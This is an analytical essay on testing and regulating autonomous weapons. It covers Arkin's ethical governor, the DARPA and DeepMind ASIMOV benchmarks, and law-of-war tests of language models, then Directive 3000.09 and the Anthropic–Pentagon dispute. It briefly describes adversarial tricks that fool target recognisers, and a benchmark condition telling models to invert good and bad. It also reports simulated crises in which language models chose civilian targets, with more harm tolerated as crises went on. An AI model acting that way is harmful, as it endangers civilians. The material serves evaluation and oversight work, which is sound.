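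Some fakes might be invisible to people. Researchers marked stop signs in a way that looked like ordinary wear but made a neural network classify every sign as a speed limit. An enemy could use the same trick to hide a real red cross from a weapon, or to make the weapon detect one that no human can see. But the researchers had cropped their pictures by hand. Galliott and Scholz cite a second group, which repeated the test with software that had to find the sign in the picture first, and it identified every stop sign correctly. This makes the attack look harder in practice, though two experiments with road signs don't show what a determined army could do.

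They would also publish the software and its training pictures, so that poorer countries can use them and researchers can find the flaws. An enemy could then practise against the same software. Even so, a weapon fooled into overlooking a real red cross is no worse than the missiles armies use now. A fake red cross that protects an ammunition store is a military loss for the attacker, and if fakes often work, commanders will want to turn the recognition off.

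### What became of the governor

The project ended around 2010. Arkin told Weng in 2017 that his group had intended the system only as a proof of concept that others could develop, not for use in the field. He had given his results to the Pentagon but told Communications of the ACM that he received little or no feedback. There is no public evidence that any armed force uses the governor. His group later adapted it for a robot that helps Parkinson's patients and their carers get along, using guidelines from occupational therapy instead of the law of war.

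Arkin continued to believe in the idea. In 2014 he wrote that existing law might be adequate and that a moratorium on autonomous weapons was more appropriate than a ban. In the 2017 interview he still recommended such weapons only for narrow uses in high-intensity combat between states, though his view may have changed since.

The nearest thing to a commercial version of Arkin's governor is Athena AI, an Australian system that marks people and places on a battlefield that a soldier must not target, such as civilians, surrendered troops and hospitals, according to the engineering magazine *create*. In March 2023 the drone maker Red Cat licensed Athena's image-recognition software for a military drone, the Teal 2. *AI & Computer Vision Capabilities for Teal 2 Military Drone* (Ball, 2023) lists functions that include tracking objects and identifying weapons, body poses and the markers that friendly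 troops wear at night. Athena AI advises the soldier, but none of these functions can stop the soldier from firing.

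## Measuring a robot's ethics: the DARPA and Google DeepMind test programmes

Arkin's group wrote the scenarios in which it tested its governor, and judged the results itself. An army that wants to buy such software needs a more independent test of how well it works. Two research programmes have since tried to score a robot's ethical conduct. Both are named after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose Three Laws of Robotics (1942) begin by forbidding robots to harm people, but they are otherwise unrelated. DARPA's programme, launched in 2024, concerns autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind's benchmark, released in 2025, tests whether the AI models that run robots in places such as homes and offices recognise dangerous instructions.

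### What DARPA is paying for

DARPA's ASIMOV programme funds ways to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a system is to act in it. It does not fund weapons or the software that controls them. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), compares the second measure to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature a piece of equipment is. A tester might one day write that a drone has reached "Responsible" level 5 and "Equitable" level 8. These names come from the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which are responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

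The call borrows three terms from software engineering. The Reference is the set of criteria for a class of systems, in this case autonomous weapons. An Instance is a particular scenario, such as an aircraft searching for targets on the ground. An Approach is the system under test.

Contractors also have to build a scenario generator, a simulator that produces many versions of a scenario as cameras, lasers and radar would record it. Testers can make the scenario harder in steps, for example by cutting the robot's communications, changing the rules of engagement or having the enemy use deception. The system under test needs "test ports", outputs that show its intermediate steps as well as its final decision. Such outputs would be hard to get from a learned policy like the laundry robot's.

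DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent "a key facet" of the programme. The commander's intent is the purpose behind an order, which is supposed to guide soldiers when the plan no longer fits the situation. The other values to be measured come from military doctrine, the law of war, the rules of engagement and any ethical standards the contractors can list. An army needs weapons that do what its commanders want. But the law often leaves a choice, such as whether to wait an hour so that a few more civilians can leave, and then the commander's preference will probably count as the right answer.

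In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named the seven organisations it had hired: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. CoVar received $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) and uses the same commercial simulator as Kitware (Military Embedded Systems describes the partnership). Arizona State University shares the University of New South Wales's contract, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). A government team checks the contractors' work, and an outside group advises on ethics, law and social effects.

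The plan had two one-year phases. By the end of the first, a contractor's test was supposed to cover 80% of the scenarios and return the correct level in 68% of trials. By the end of the second, both figures were supposed to reach 95%. DARPA's worked example, however, measures how consistent the scores are, not whether they are correct. In it, 30 of 50 slightly different scenarios receive the same score, which counts as 60%. A test that gave every weapon a 3 would therefore score 100% on this measure.

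If the programme runs for two years from its first contracts, it will end around the end of 2026. DARPA does not appear to have cancelled it, though its current status is unclear. The New Republic reported a budget of $5 million for 2024 and $22 million for 2025, and the 2026 request still included ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*. The public results so far seem to be a few papers, not a finished set of readiness levels.

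### How a simulated drone got its score

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from Kitware's team, is the most detailed of these papers. It divides the five principles into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, then 135 "observables", which a program can read from the simulator's records, such as whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. The tester describes a scenario in English, including ranges such as one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model turns the description into simulator settings, and another program generates thousands of variations.

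Each observable has a table of the factors that make it difficult. For detecting vehicles, these are rain, fog, the drone's altitude and the number of hours from midday, and each factor gets a rating $r_j$ from 10 (easy) to 100. The difficulty of the run is the lowest rating:

$$d = \min(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k)$$

A run's difficulty is set by its lowest-rated condition, so that a success certifies the drone only up to the least demanding condition it faced. This is cautious for successes but misleading for failures. In the thickest fog at midday, the fog is rated 100 and the hour is rated 10, so the run counts as difficulty 10. A drone that misses a vehicle in that fog will appear to have failed an easy test.

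When the drone passes an observable, it earns a score about equal to the difficulty. When it fails, it earns no score for that observable, and its "confidence", the share of observables passed, goes down. A group of observables gets the lowest score among those the drone passed, so failing an easy observable can raise the group's score. In the paper's example, a drone faces observables with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50. If it passes all three, it scores 30 with a confidence of 100%. If it fails only the easiest one, it scores 50 with a confidence of 67%. Diller and colleagues point out this effect, and the two numbers together are informative, but someone selling the drone could quote only the score.

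Diller and colleagues tried the method on a simple simulated quadcopter that had to find and report military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 configurations of the scenario. The drone recognised civilians, enemy forces and other objects well, and it usually completed its mission. But it did badly on a requirement not to mark targets close to bystanders, even in runs rated low in difficulty. They concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present.

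That finding is useful because this drone would have passed a test of mission success alone. It was also easy to make, because the paper's conditions for engaging a target concern how certain the identification is and don't mention bystanders. The test therefore detected a missing rule. It would take far more runs to detect that a drone has the rule but misapplies it once in a thousand missions.

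### The baseline and the weights

Arkin is also working on the programme, with engineers from Lockheed Martin. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a scheme that gives a weapon a number and, optionally, a letter. Zero means the proposed use is illegal. One means minimal legal compliance, as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that. The letters reward conduct beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm and accepting the drawbacks of doing so.

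The example is again the convoy between the hospital, the apartment building and the taxi. Presumably, a drone that bombed the convoy and endangered the people in the taxi could get a 1 if the lawyer considered the strike lawful, while one that used its less effective but more precise missiles might also earn the A.

A single score has to combine values that pull in different directions, and the result can depend on the weights. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, demonstrated this at the University of New South Wales with US defence funding, though they do not mention ASIMOV. They wanted to rank two scenarios by how suitable they were for an autonomous weapon. In invented data, the first scored 15 for protecting friendly forces and 4 for proportionality, and the second scored 8 and 10. If $w$ is the weight on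 protecting friendly forces, the totals are

$$S_1 = 15w + 4(1-w), \qquad S_2 = 8w + 10(1-w)$$

The first scenario ranks higher if $w$ is above 6/13, or about 0.46, and the second ranks higher if it is below. Akay and colleagues tried three methods. Two gave weights of 0.54 and 0.50 and the third gave 0.07, so the ranking depended on the choice of method.

The methods calculate these weights from how much each value varies between simulations, and the third also compares that variation with an expert's expectations. None of the weights reflects anyone's view of how much civilian lives matter. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties are high in every scenario, "casualties contribute less to the decision and should be given less weight". This is reasonable for choosing among equally deadly options, since casualties can't distinguish them, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to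 attack at all. Akay and colleagues assume that people have already done the hardest part, which is building the importance of each value into the scales.

### Google DeepMind's questions

The other ASIMOV began as a set of questions about everyday hazards. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense rules that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them.

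Some questions start from ordinary pictures taken in homes and offices by robots or by people wearing cameras. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it to the picture. Gemini then writes a context and several instructions, some harmless and some not. The context matters because a demolition robot may reasonably use a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table, but a robot butler clearing the dishes may not. A model taking the test has to judge whether each instruction is undesirable.

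Other questions come from US hospital records of 338,265 injuries in 2023. Gemini turns a record into a situation, such as slicing carrots on a mandoline, and pairs it with better actions and worse ones, such as forgetting to use the guard. A model makes a question harder by adding a detail that should reverse the answer. A third group contains dilemmas, many from science fiction.

People then voted on the right answers for only a small part of the material. The full collection contains 2.9 million instructions, nearly all for training. The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

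The researchers found that a model could often answer a question about a picture without using the picture. They therefore took 59 new pictures and wrote instructions such as "Place finger under this", which are dangerous only if the picture shows something like a blade. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, with generated videos, questions about what a robot can physically do, and better coverage of rare injuries.

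### Rules in plain English

In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Arkin's solution was to translate rules into logic. Models that understand English make this translation unnecessary, because developers can put the rules in front of every request. Sermanet and colleagues call such a text a constitution, and they generate and revise it as follows.

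1. When Gemini invents a dangerous instruction, it also writes a rule that would prevent it. The picture with the chainsaw produced "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
2. A program goes through the rules one by one. It adds a rule to the constitution only if no existing rule covers the same ground and the new one creates no ethical conflict.
3. A language model looks for a case in which the rule would give the wrong result, and amends the rule to fit. Asimov's First Law, for example, could stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the model changed it to allow for minimising harm.
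4. The model repeats step 3 until it finds no more such cases, or for a set number of rounds.
5. People review the constitution and edit it before any robot uses it.

To score a constitution, the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each instruction violated it, and counted how often the answer matched the human label. When testing the model without a constitution, they asked it whether the instruction was undesirable.

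| Rules | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| None | 83.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% |
| 32 rules generated from pictures | 79.1% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% |
| 128 rules generated from pictures, after ten rounds | 87.7% |
| Two lines headed "Good Person", after one round | 88.8% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a top agreement score of 84.3% with a constitution, against 58.6% without one. Each figure is the average of two tests. In the ordinary test, the constitution raised agreement by only about four points. In the other, which told the model to swap good and bad while still obeying any constitution it had, agreement rose from 33.6% to 80.9%. Hostile inputs can still defeat written rules, because a robot that receives false information about its surroundings can't tell that it is breaking them.

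Even the four-point gain is uncertain. The two questions were worded differently, which the researchers say puts the model without rules at a disadvantage. They also compared 339 constitutions and picked the best. If every constitution really agreed with people 84% of the time, and each was scored independently on 1,140 answers, the best of the 339 would still score about 87% by luck. Luck probably had a smaller effect in practice, because the same model read every constitution and must have given many of the same answers, but it could explain part of the gain.

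The winning constitution is also nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. One advantage of writing rules in English is that people can check them, but rules this long are much harder to check than two lines about a good person.

### Language models and the law of war

Two other studies tested whether language models follow the law of war when they plan military operations. Unlike the hospital records and kitchen pictures, these plans involve an enemy.

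In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. They removed the names of countries and weapons, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to have memorised in training. Each scenario contained a legal problem, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building, and two experts in military law labelled it. The main legal measure was the share of these problems for which the model recommended a lawful course of action.

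The best model scored 92.0%. A small model, of the kind that could run on portable equipment, scored 31.0%. Compressing the models to fit on weaker hardware also sharply reduced performance, whereas asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced violations. An armed robot that can't rely on a radio link has to carry its own computer, so the score of a large model in a data centre doesn't show how the smaller model on board would perform.

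*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had models play opposing nations in 90 simulated crises that developed over many turns. All three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1) chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. These models are old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. A more lasting result, which a test made up of single questions would have missed, is that the models tolerated more harm as a crisis went on. The average civilian harm score of their chosen actions rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

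### Whose answer counts as right

Each of these tests compares the machine with somebody's judgement. Google used voters, Li and colleagues used two legal experts, and Arkin and colleagues would use a military lawyer. Drinkall doesn't claim to know the correct decisions and writes that in conflict there is rarely a single right answer.

This is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. Nearly everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't place a toy on a hot stove, or that an army may not bomb a working hospital that has no military use, so testers can mark those answers with confidence. But in one of Google's demonstrations, the model refused to approve cutting an egg because of a rule against harming living things. The researchers decline to call this an error, since people disagree about it too. Questions about proportionality are disputed in the same way, and a majority vote doesn't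 settle them.

Who runs the test also matters. A philosopher whose team had applied to DARPA and been rejected complained to The New Republic that the agency was paying Raytheon (now part of RTX) to work out the ethics of weapons that Raytheon would make. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for control of such weapons, replied that the contractors decide this anyway. He is probably right, but that is a reason to have someone else judge the results. DARPA's government team and outside advisers partly address this problem, although the advisers can only make recommendations.

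### From judging a scene to acting in it

A model that correctly judges a written scene has been given the facts and did not have to perceive them. In its call, DARPA explicitly aims to measure how a weapon reasons about a difficult engagement, not how well it detects and classifies objects. Separating the two helps testers find the source of an error. Diller and colleagues can replace the drone's own detections with perfect ones, and if it then stops marking targets near bystanders, they know that its detections were at fault and not its rules.

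But bystanders depend on both. Suppose a drone holds fire for 98% of the bystanders it notices and notices 80% of those who are there. If it never holds fire for the ones it misses, it spares

$$0.98 \times 0.80 \approx 78\%$$

of them. A test that describes the scene in words would report 98%.

A second gap in Google's benchmark is that it tests whether a robot can judge an instruction acceptable, but no robot carries the instruction out. A robot may correctly approve "hand her the knife" and then hold the knife by the wrong end. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* therefore describes several layers of safety, with separate systems to avoid collisions. Sermanet and colleagues also proposed a guarded "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body, much like Arkin's governor, but they did not build it.

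DARPA's simulations come closer to testing action, because the software under test has to fly the drone, but their realism limits what they can show. The second phase was supposed to compare simulated scenes with real sensor data. That would show whether the images are realistic, but not whether simulated civilians behave like real ones.

### Training for the test

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) states that Google trained its own robot models on questions like those in the benchmark. This is legitimate, and the 2.9 million instructions exist partly for that purpose, but it makes a high score harder to interpret. A model may have learned to recognise danger, or it may have learned how Gemini 1.5 Pro writes about danger, since the evaluation questions also come largely from Gemini 1.5 Pro. The robot model scored about the same as an ordinary Gemini model, so the training doesn't seem to have inflated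 its score much.

The same could happen with weapons. DARPA intends to make its test tools public, which would let critics look for flaws but also let manufacturers practise. A drone that has flown a million missions in the simulator might learn that civilians always appear as one of five standard figures, and spare only those. Testers can keep some scenarios secret and generate new ones for each test, but the drone will pass those too if they come from the same generator and use the same five figures. It would be safest to test the drone in a second simulator, built by other people, that the manufacturer has never seen.

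### How many clean trials a rare failure needs

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If Diller and colleagues' drone had passed all 215 runs, the bound would have been 1.4%, or about one failure in 70 missions. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 missions, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so they would then need about 47,000 trials.

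A simulator can run 30,000 trials, which nobody will do with real missiles, and this is the best argument for DARPA's scenario generators. But the bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the 30,000 runs were 100 scenarios with 300 small variations each, such as slightly thicker fog or a truck moved a few metres, and the weapon handled all the variations of a scenario in the same way, they would contain only 100 separate pieces of evidence. The bound would then be 3%, not 0.01%. The 215 runs may not be independent either. The published settings for direction, concealment and civilians allow only 72 combinations, so it is unclear how different the runs were. With 72 independent trials, the bound would be 4.2%.

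The bound also applies only to the mix of situations the generator produces. If one scenario in 100 includes a clinic, then 30,000 clean runs include about 300 with clinics, and the bound for missions near clinics is 1%. The clean record provides no bound for situations the generator never produces.

### The testers' reply

The people who build these tests know that the tests are imperfect. T. J. Klausutis, who manages DARPA's programme, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible", but he thinks the stakes are too high not to try. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who was a visiting scholar at DARPA, told The New Republic that it would be useful to show more definitively whether a computer can capture ethics.

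Their strongest argument is that no one can refuse a bad system without measurements. An officer who suspects that a drone endangers civilians has only an opinion to set against the manufacturer's video of a successful mission. If the drone repeatedly marks targets beside bystanders in tests, the officer can cite those results in a written objection. The test doesn't need to settle what proportionality means or cover every situation in war to serve this purpose. A few clear failures in ordinary situations are enough to reject a weapon, whereas approving one takes tens of thousands of trials without failure and considerable trust in the simulator.

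This seems right, and it suggests that testers should publish lists of failures along with any score. The errors a model makes on 8% of legal problems could show that it is unfit for use, even if its advice on the other 92% is lawful. The argument also depends on someone being obliged to look at the results and having the power to reject the system. DARPA says it is not writing a formal standard, so a low score would not by itself keep a weapon out of service. Whether a weapon enters service is a matter for official weapons testing.

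## The American rule: Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, an order from the Department of Defense to its own staff and the armed forces, is the main American rule on which autonomous weapons may enter service. It requires tests, a legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, the approval of three senior officials. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, although many people think it does.

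The Department of Defense first issued the directive in 2012. The latest known version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023 and may be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, that required the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. No replacement seems to be public, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to what the rule requires.

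That text was itself a revision, which lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The 2026 update could change more, because NSPM-11 is meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defence secretary that a rushed rewrite could lead to accidents that kill American troops or civilians in allied countries. He argued that an adversary might even provoke such an accident so that the host country closes its bases to US forces.

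### Human judgement without a human trigger

Under the directive, a weapon's design must let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The text doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. If a weapon picks its own targets, a commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch it.

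Even people who work with the rule have got this wrong. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones for the Pentagon, said the policy required a person to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he "is simply wrong".

The directive contains some firmer limits. A weapon must finish its attacks within the period and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Engineers can enforce these limits with a fixed boundary outside the learned policy. Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour they did not anticipate.

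The directive sets no passing score for these tests. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and its definitions add that this doesn't require a weapon never to attack. That is sensible, because otherwise a weapon that never attacked would have the best safety record. But the directive leaves officials to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable for each weapon.

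### Two approvals, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

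In the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that operators have adequate training, and that lawyers have completed their review. They must also verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings or its input data.

Four classes of weapon don't need this senior review:

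- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects;
- weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as electronic jamming.

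All four still need testing and a legal review. No autonomous weapon that targets people qualifies for an exemption. The directive does not cover mines, although the ICRC regards them as simple autonomous weapons.

The first exemption is the hardest to apply. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack one formation that scouts had spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one. The classification also depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a mission alone, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator made the final decision on each attack. Such a drone needs senior review if the armed forces intend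 to use it in an autonomous mode, but not if they intend an operator to always make that decision.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause sets no time limit. It doesn't cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so a weapon should not enter service untested even with a waiver.

### A drone with a new recogniser every week

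A hypothetical drone searches a patch of desert for enemy tanks and attacks them without human input. It is an autonomous weapon and needs both approvals because "enemy tanks" is a general class, not a particular formation. After it receives both, engineers retrain its target recogniser every week on the latest footage from the front.

The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data, partly to correct mistakes. Any change after the initial operational tests must go through "appropriate" testing to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The drone therefore needs some new testing at its first update.

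A new senior approval is another matter. The service needs one only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, so that the weapon is outside the scope of the approval. This is how the two tests would probably apply:

| Update | New testing | New senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same tanks in the same desert | Yes, perhaps automated | Probably not |
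| Pictures of tanks under a new kind of camouflage | Yes | Only if the original approval didn't allow for such countermeasures |
| A different type of neural network | Yes, possibly of the whole weapon | Probably |
| Pictures from a town, so that the drone can operate there | Yes, in the new surroundings | Almost certainly |
| Utility trucks added to the list of targets | Yes | Almost certainly |

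In the last three cases, the service would have to get approval again before formal development and before fielding, and it could hardly do that within a week.

The directive doesn't define "substantially". If every retraining counted, this one drone would need 104 approvals a year from some of the busiest people in the Pentagon, so officials are likely to read the word loosely. The danger then is that small changes add up. Suppose the recogniser starts with a false alarm rate of 1%. Each week testers compare the new version with the previous one, and they accept it if the rate has risen by no more than 0.1 percentage points. After 52 updates the rate could be 6.2%. If the drone then flew over the town with 10 lawful targets among 1,000 vehicles, and still found 95% of those targets, the civilian share of the vehicles it flagged would be

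$$\frac{990 \times 0.062}{990 \times 0.062 + 10 \times 0.95} = \frac{61.4}{70.9} \approx 87\%$$

With the original recogniser the share was about half. None of the 52 updates would have looked substantial.

The remedy is to compare each version with the one the officials approved. This also seems to be the better reading of the directive, because its standard is the "previously approved" weapon. Testers would need to keep the original results and rerun the same tests every week, along with new ones for new conditions. The directive calls for simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible. If a simulated mission takes one minute of computing, 100 processors can run 30,000 missions in five hours, but the testing of every weekly update then depends heavily on the simulator.

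Someone also has to notice when an update requires a new approval. The service that owns the drone judges this first, and it probably wants the update. It can ask the working group for advice but doesn't have to. Regional commanders are a second check, because they must make sure that nobody uses a modified weapon without the approval that the modification requires. They may want the update even more than the service does.

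### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The state must do this when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia, though only a minority are known to have a regular review procedure. Israel and India are among the states that have not joined. The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but has not ratified it, though it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

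An autonomous weapon's recogniser makes part of the decision about whom to shoot, which a lawyer reviewing a rifle doesn't have to predict. A lawyer reviewing an autonomous weapon needs to know how often, and where, the recogniser mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, so the review relies on tests of one particular version.

The 2023 directive requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous weapons. Unlike the rule on senior approval, this clause doesn't contain the word "substantially". Read literally, it would require a new legal review of the drone after each weekly retraining. The ICRC would demand a new review whenever learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets, and retraining the recogniser does that almost by definition.

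Lawyers might be able to do a quick review every week if they decide beforehand which results they need. They might approve the drone for desert use as long as its false alarm rate stays below 1%, and look at it again only if a version fails that test or somebody changes the targets or the area. They would then be reviewing the retraining procedure and its limits instead of the details of each version. American regulators already do something similar for medical software, whose makers can get planned changes approved in advance.

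Its weakness is that the tests cover only what someone thought to include. Retraining can alter skills that nobody was trying to change, as experiments with robot arms have shown. A recogniser that improves on camouflaged tanks might get worse at recognising ambulances, and it will still pass the weekly test if the test includes no ambulances. Regular checks by people looking for new kinds of failure would help, but they take time.

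None of this works for a drone that keeps learning during its flight. Nobody can test or review the version that will make the decision, because it doesn't exist yet when the drone takes off. The 2023 directive doesn't expressly forbid such a weapon. Its requirement to test any further change comes close, but a developer could argue that the learning method was part of the approved design. A plain rule against changing the target recogniser during a mission would close that gap with little military disadvantage, since engineers could still retrain it between flights.

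In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. The British policy rules out a kind of weapon, whereas the American directive mostly specifies which officials must give approval. This difference may be small in practice, because "context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as the directive's "appropriate". The firmer difference is that Britain is bound by treaty under Article 36, while the United States can rewrite its own policy.

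### What the department discloses

There is no public list of weapons that have passed the senior review. DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that officials repeatedly refused to discuss individual weapons after the 2023 revision, and it found little change three years later. Just Security knew of no reports that the US had authorised an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the Defense Department has not denied authorising one. A 2024 law requires annual reports to Congress on approvals and deployments, so legislators can see more than the public can.

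This secrecy makes it hard to judge the rule. If the officials have never refused a weapon, that could mean the services submit only good ones, the threat of review deters bad ones, or the review is a formality. Officials could publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers without revealing what any weapon can do.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the armed services, sets standards for realistic testing and decides what testing a changed weapon needs. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office evaluates only the programmes it oversees, and for the others, the service buying the weapon does the testing.

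Army Times reports in *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* that the administration wants to raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops uncrewed and autonomous weapons, from $225 million to $55 billion. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners would have the defence secretary delegate existing powers if Congress does not provide new ones in time.

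The case for speed is serious. Cheap drones dominate the war in Ukraine, and Iran has used drones against American forces in the Persian Gulf. A weapon can't protect anyone while it spends two years in review, and the enemy may have changed tactics by the time it arrives. A spokesperson for the US counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

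But the directive's senior review does not delay most of these defences, because the directive already exempts supervised weapons that shoot down drones attacking a base. The review mainly affects weapons that search for targets, where a mistake is more likely to kill civilians and the need is usually less immediate. Paying for more testers and simulators is probably the better way to save time on those weapons, because the evidence would be ready sooner.

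Congress may put some of the rule into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the existing review a legal requirement, require weapons to record how they selected targets, and create a register of failures and near misses. It also urges the department to take full advantage of autonomous weapons. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. A law would at least answer one critic's objection, quoted in Small Wars Journal, that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive without asking Congress.

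### When the supplier sets the limit

In early 2026 Anthropic, the private company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive does by refusing to let the department use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth had told the department to make AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then told the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

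Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The department replied that decisions about lawful military operations belong to the government, not to a supplier. It also said it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement.

The department has a point about accountability. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and commanders can't plan an operation around software that its maker might switch off. Its other reply is weaker, because the directive allows officials to approve the weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude. If the department had no plans for them, the exclusion would have constrained it little at the time, although it may reasonably have feared that other suppliers would add their own conditions.

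Anthropic's objection, as far as it concerned reliability, resembled a jet engine maker's statement of the temperatures at which its engine works, which nobody regards as a veto over the air force. Independent tests could show whether the objection was still justified. But no test could settle a moral objection to machines that choose whom to kill, and by raising one the company would be claiming a say in policy.

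A supplier's contract is an incomplete safeguard. The department can buy from a competitor with looser terms, and the supplier may not be able to see how anyone uses its model on a classified network. The directive defines "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons but not "fully autonomous" ones, so a contract that excludes "fully autonomous" weapons would have to say whether that covers systems such as a supervised missile defence that fires by itself.

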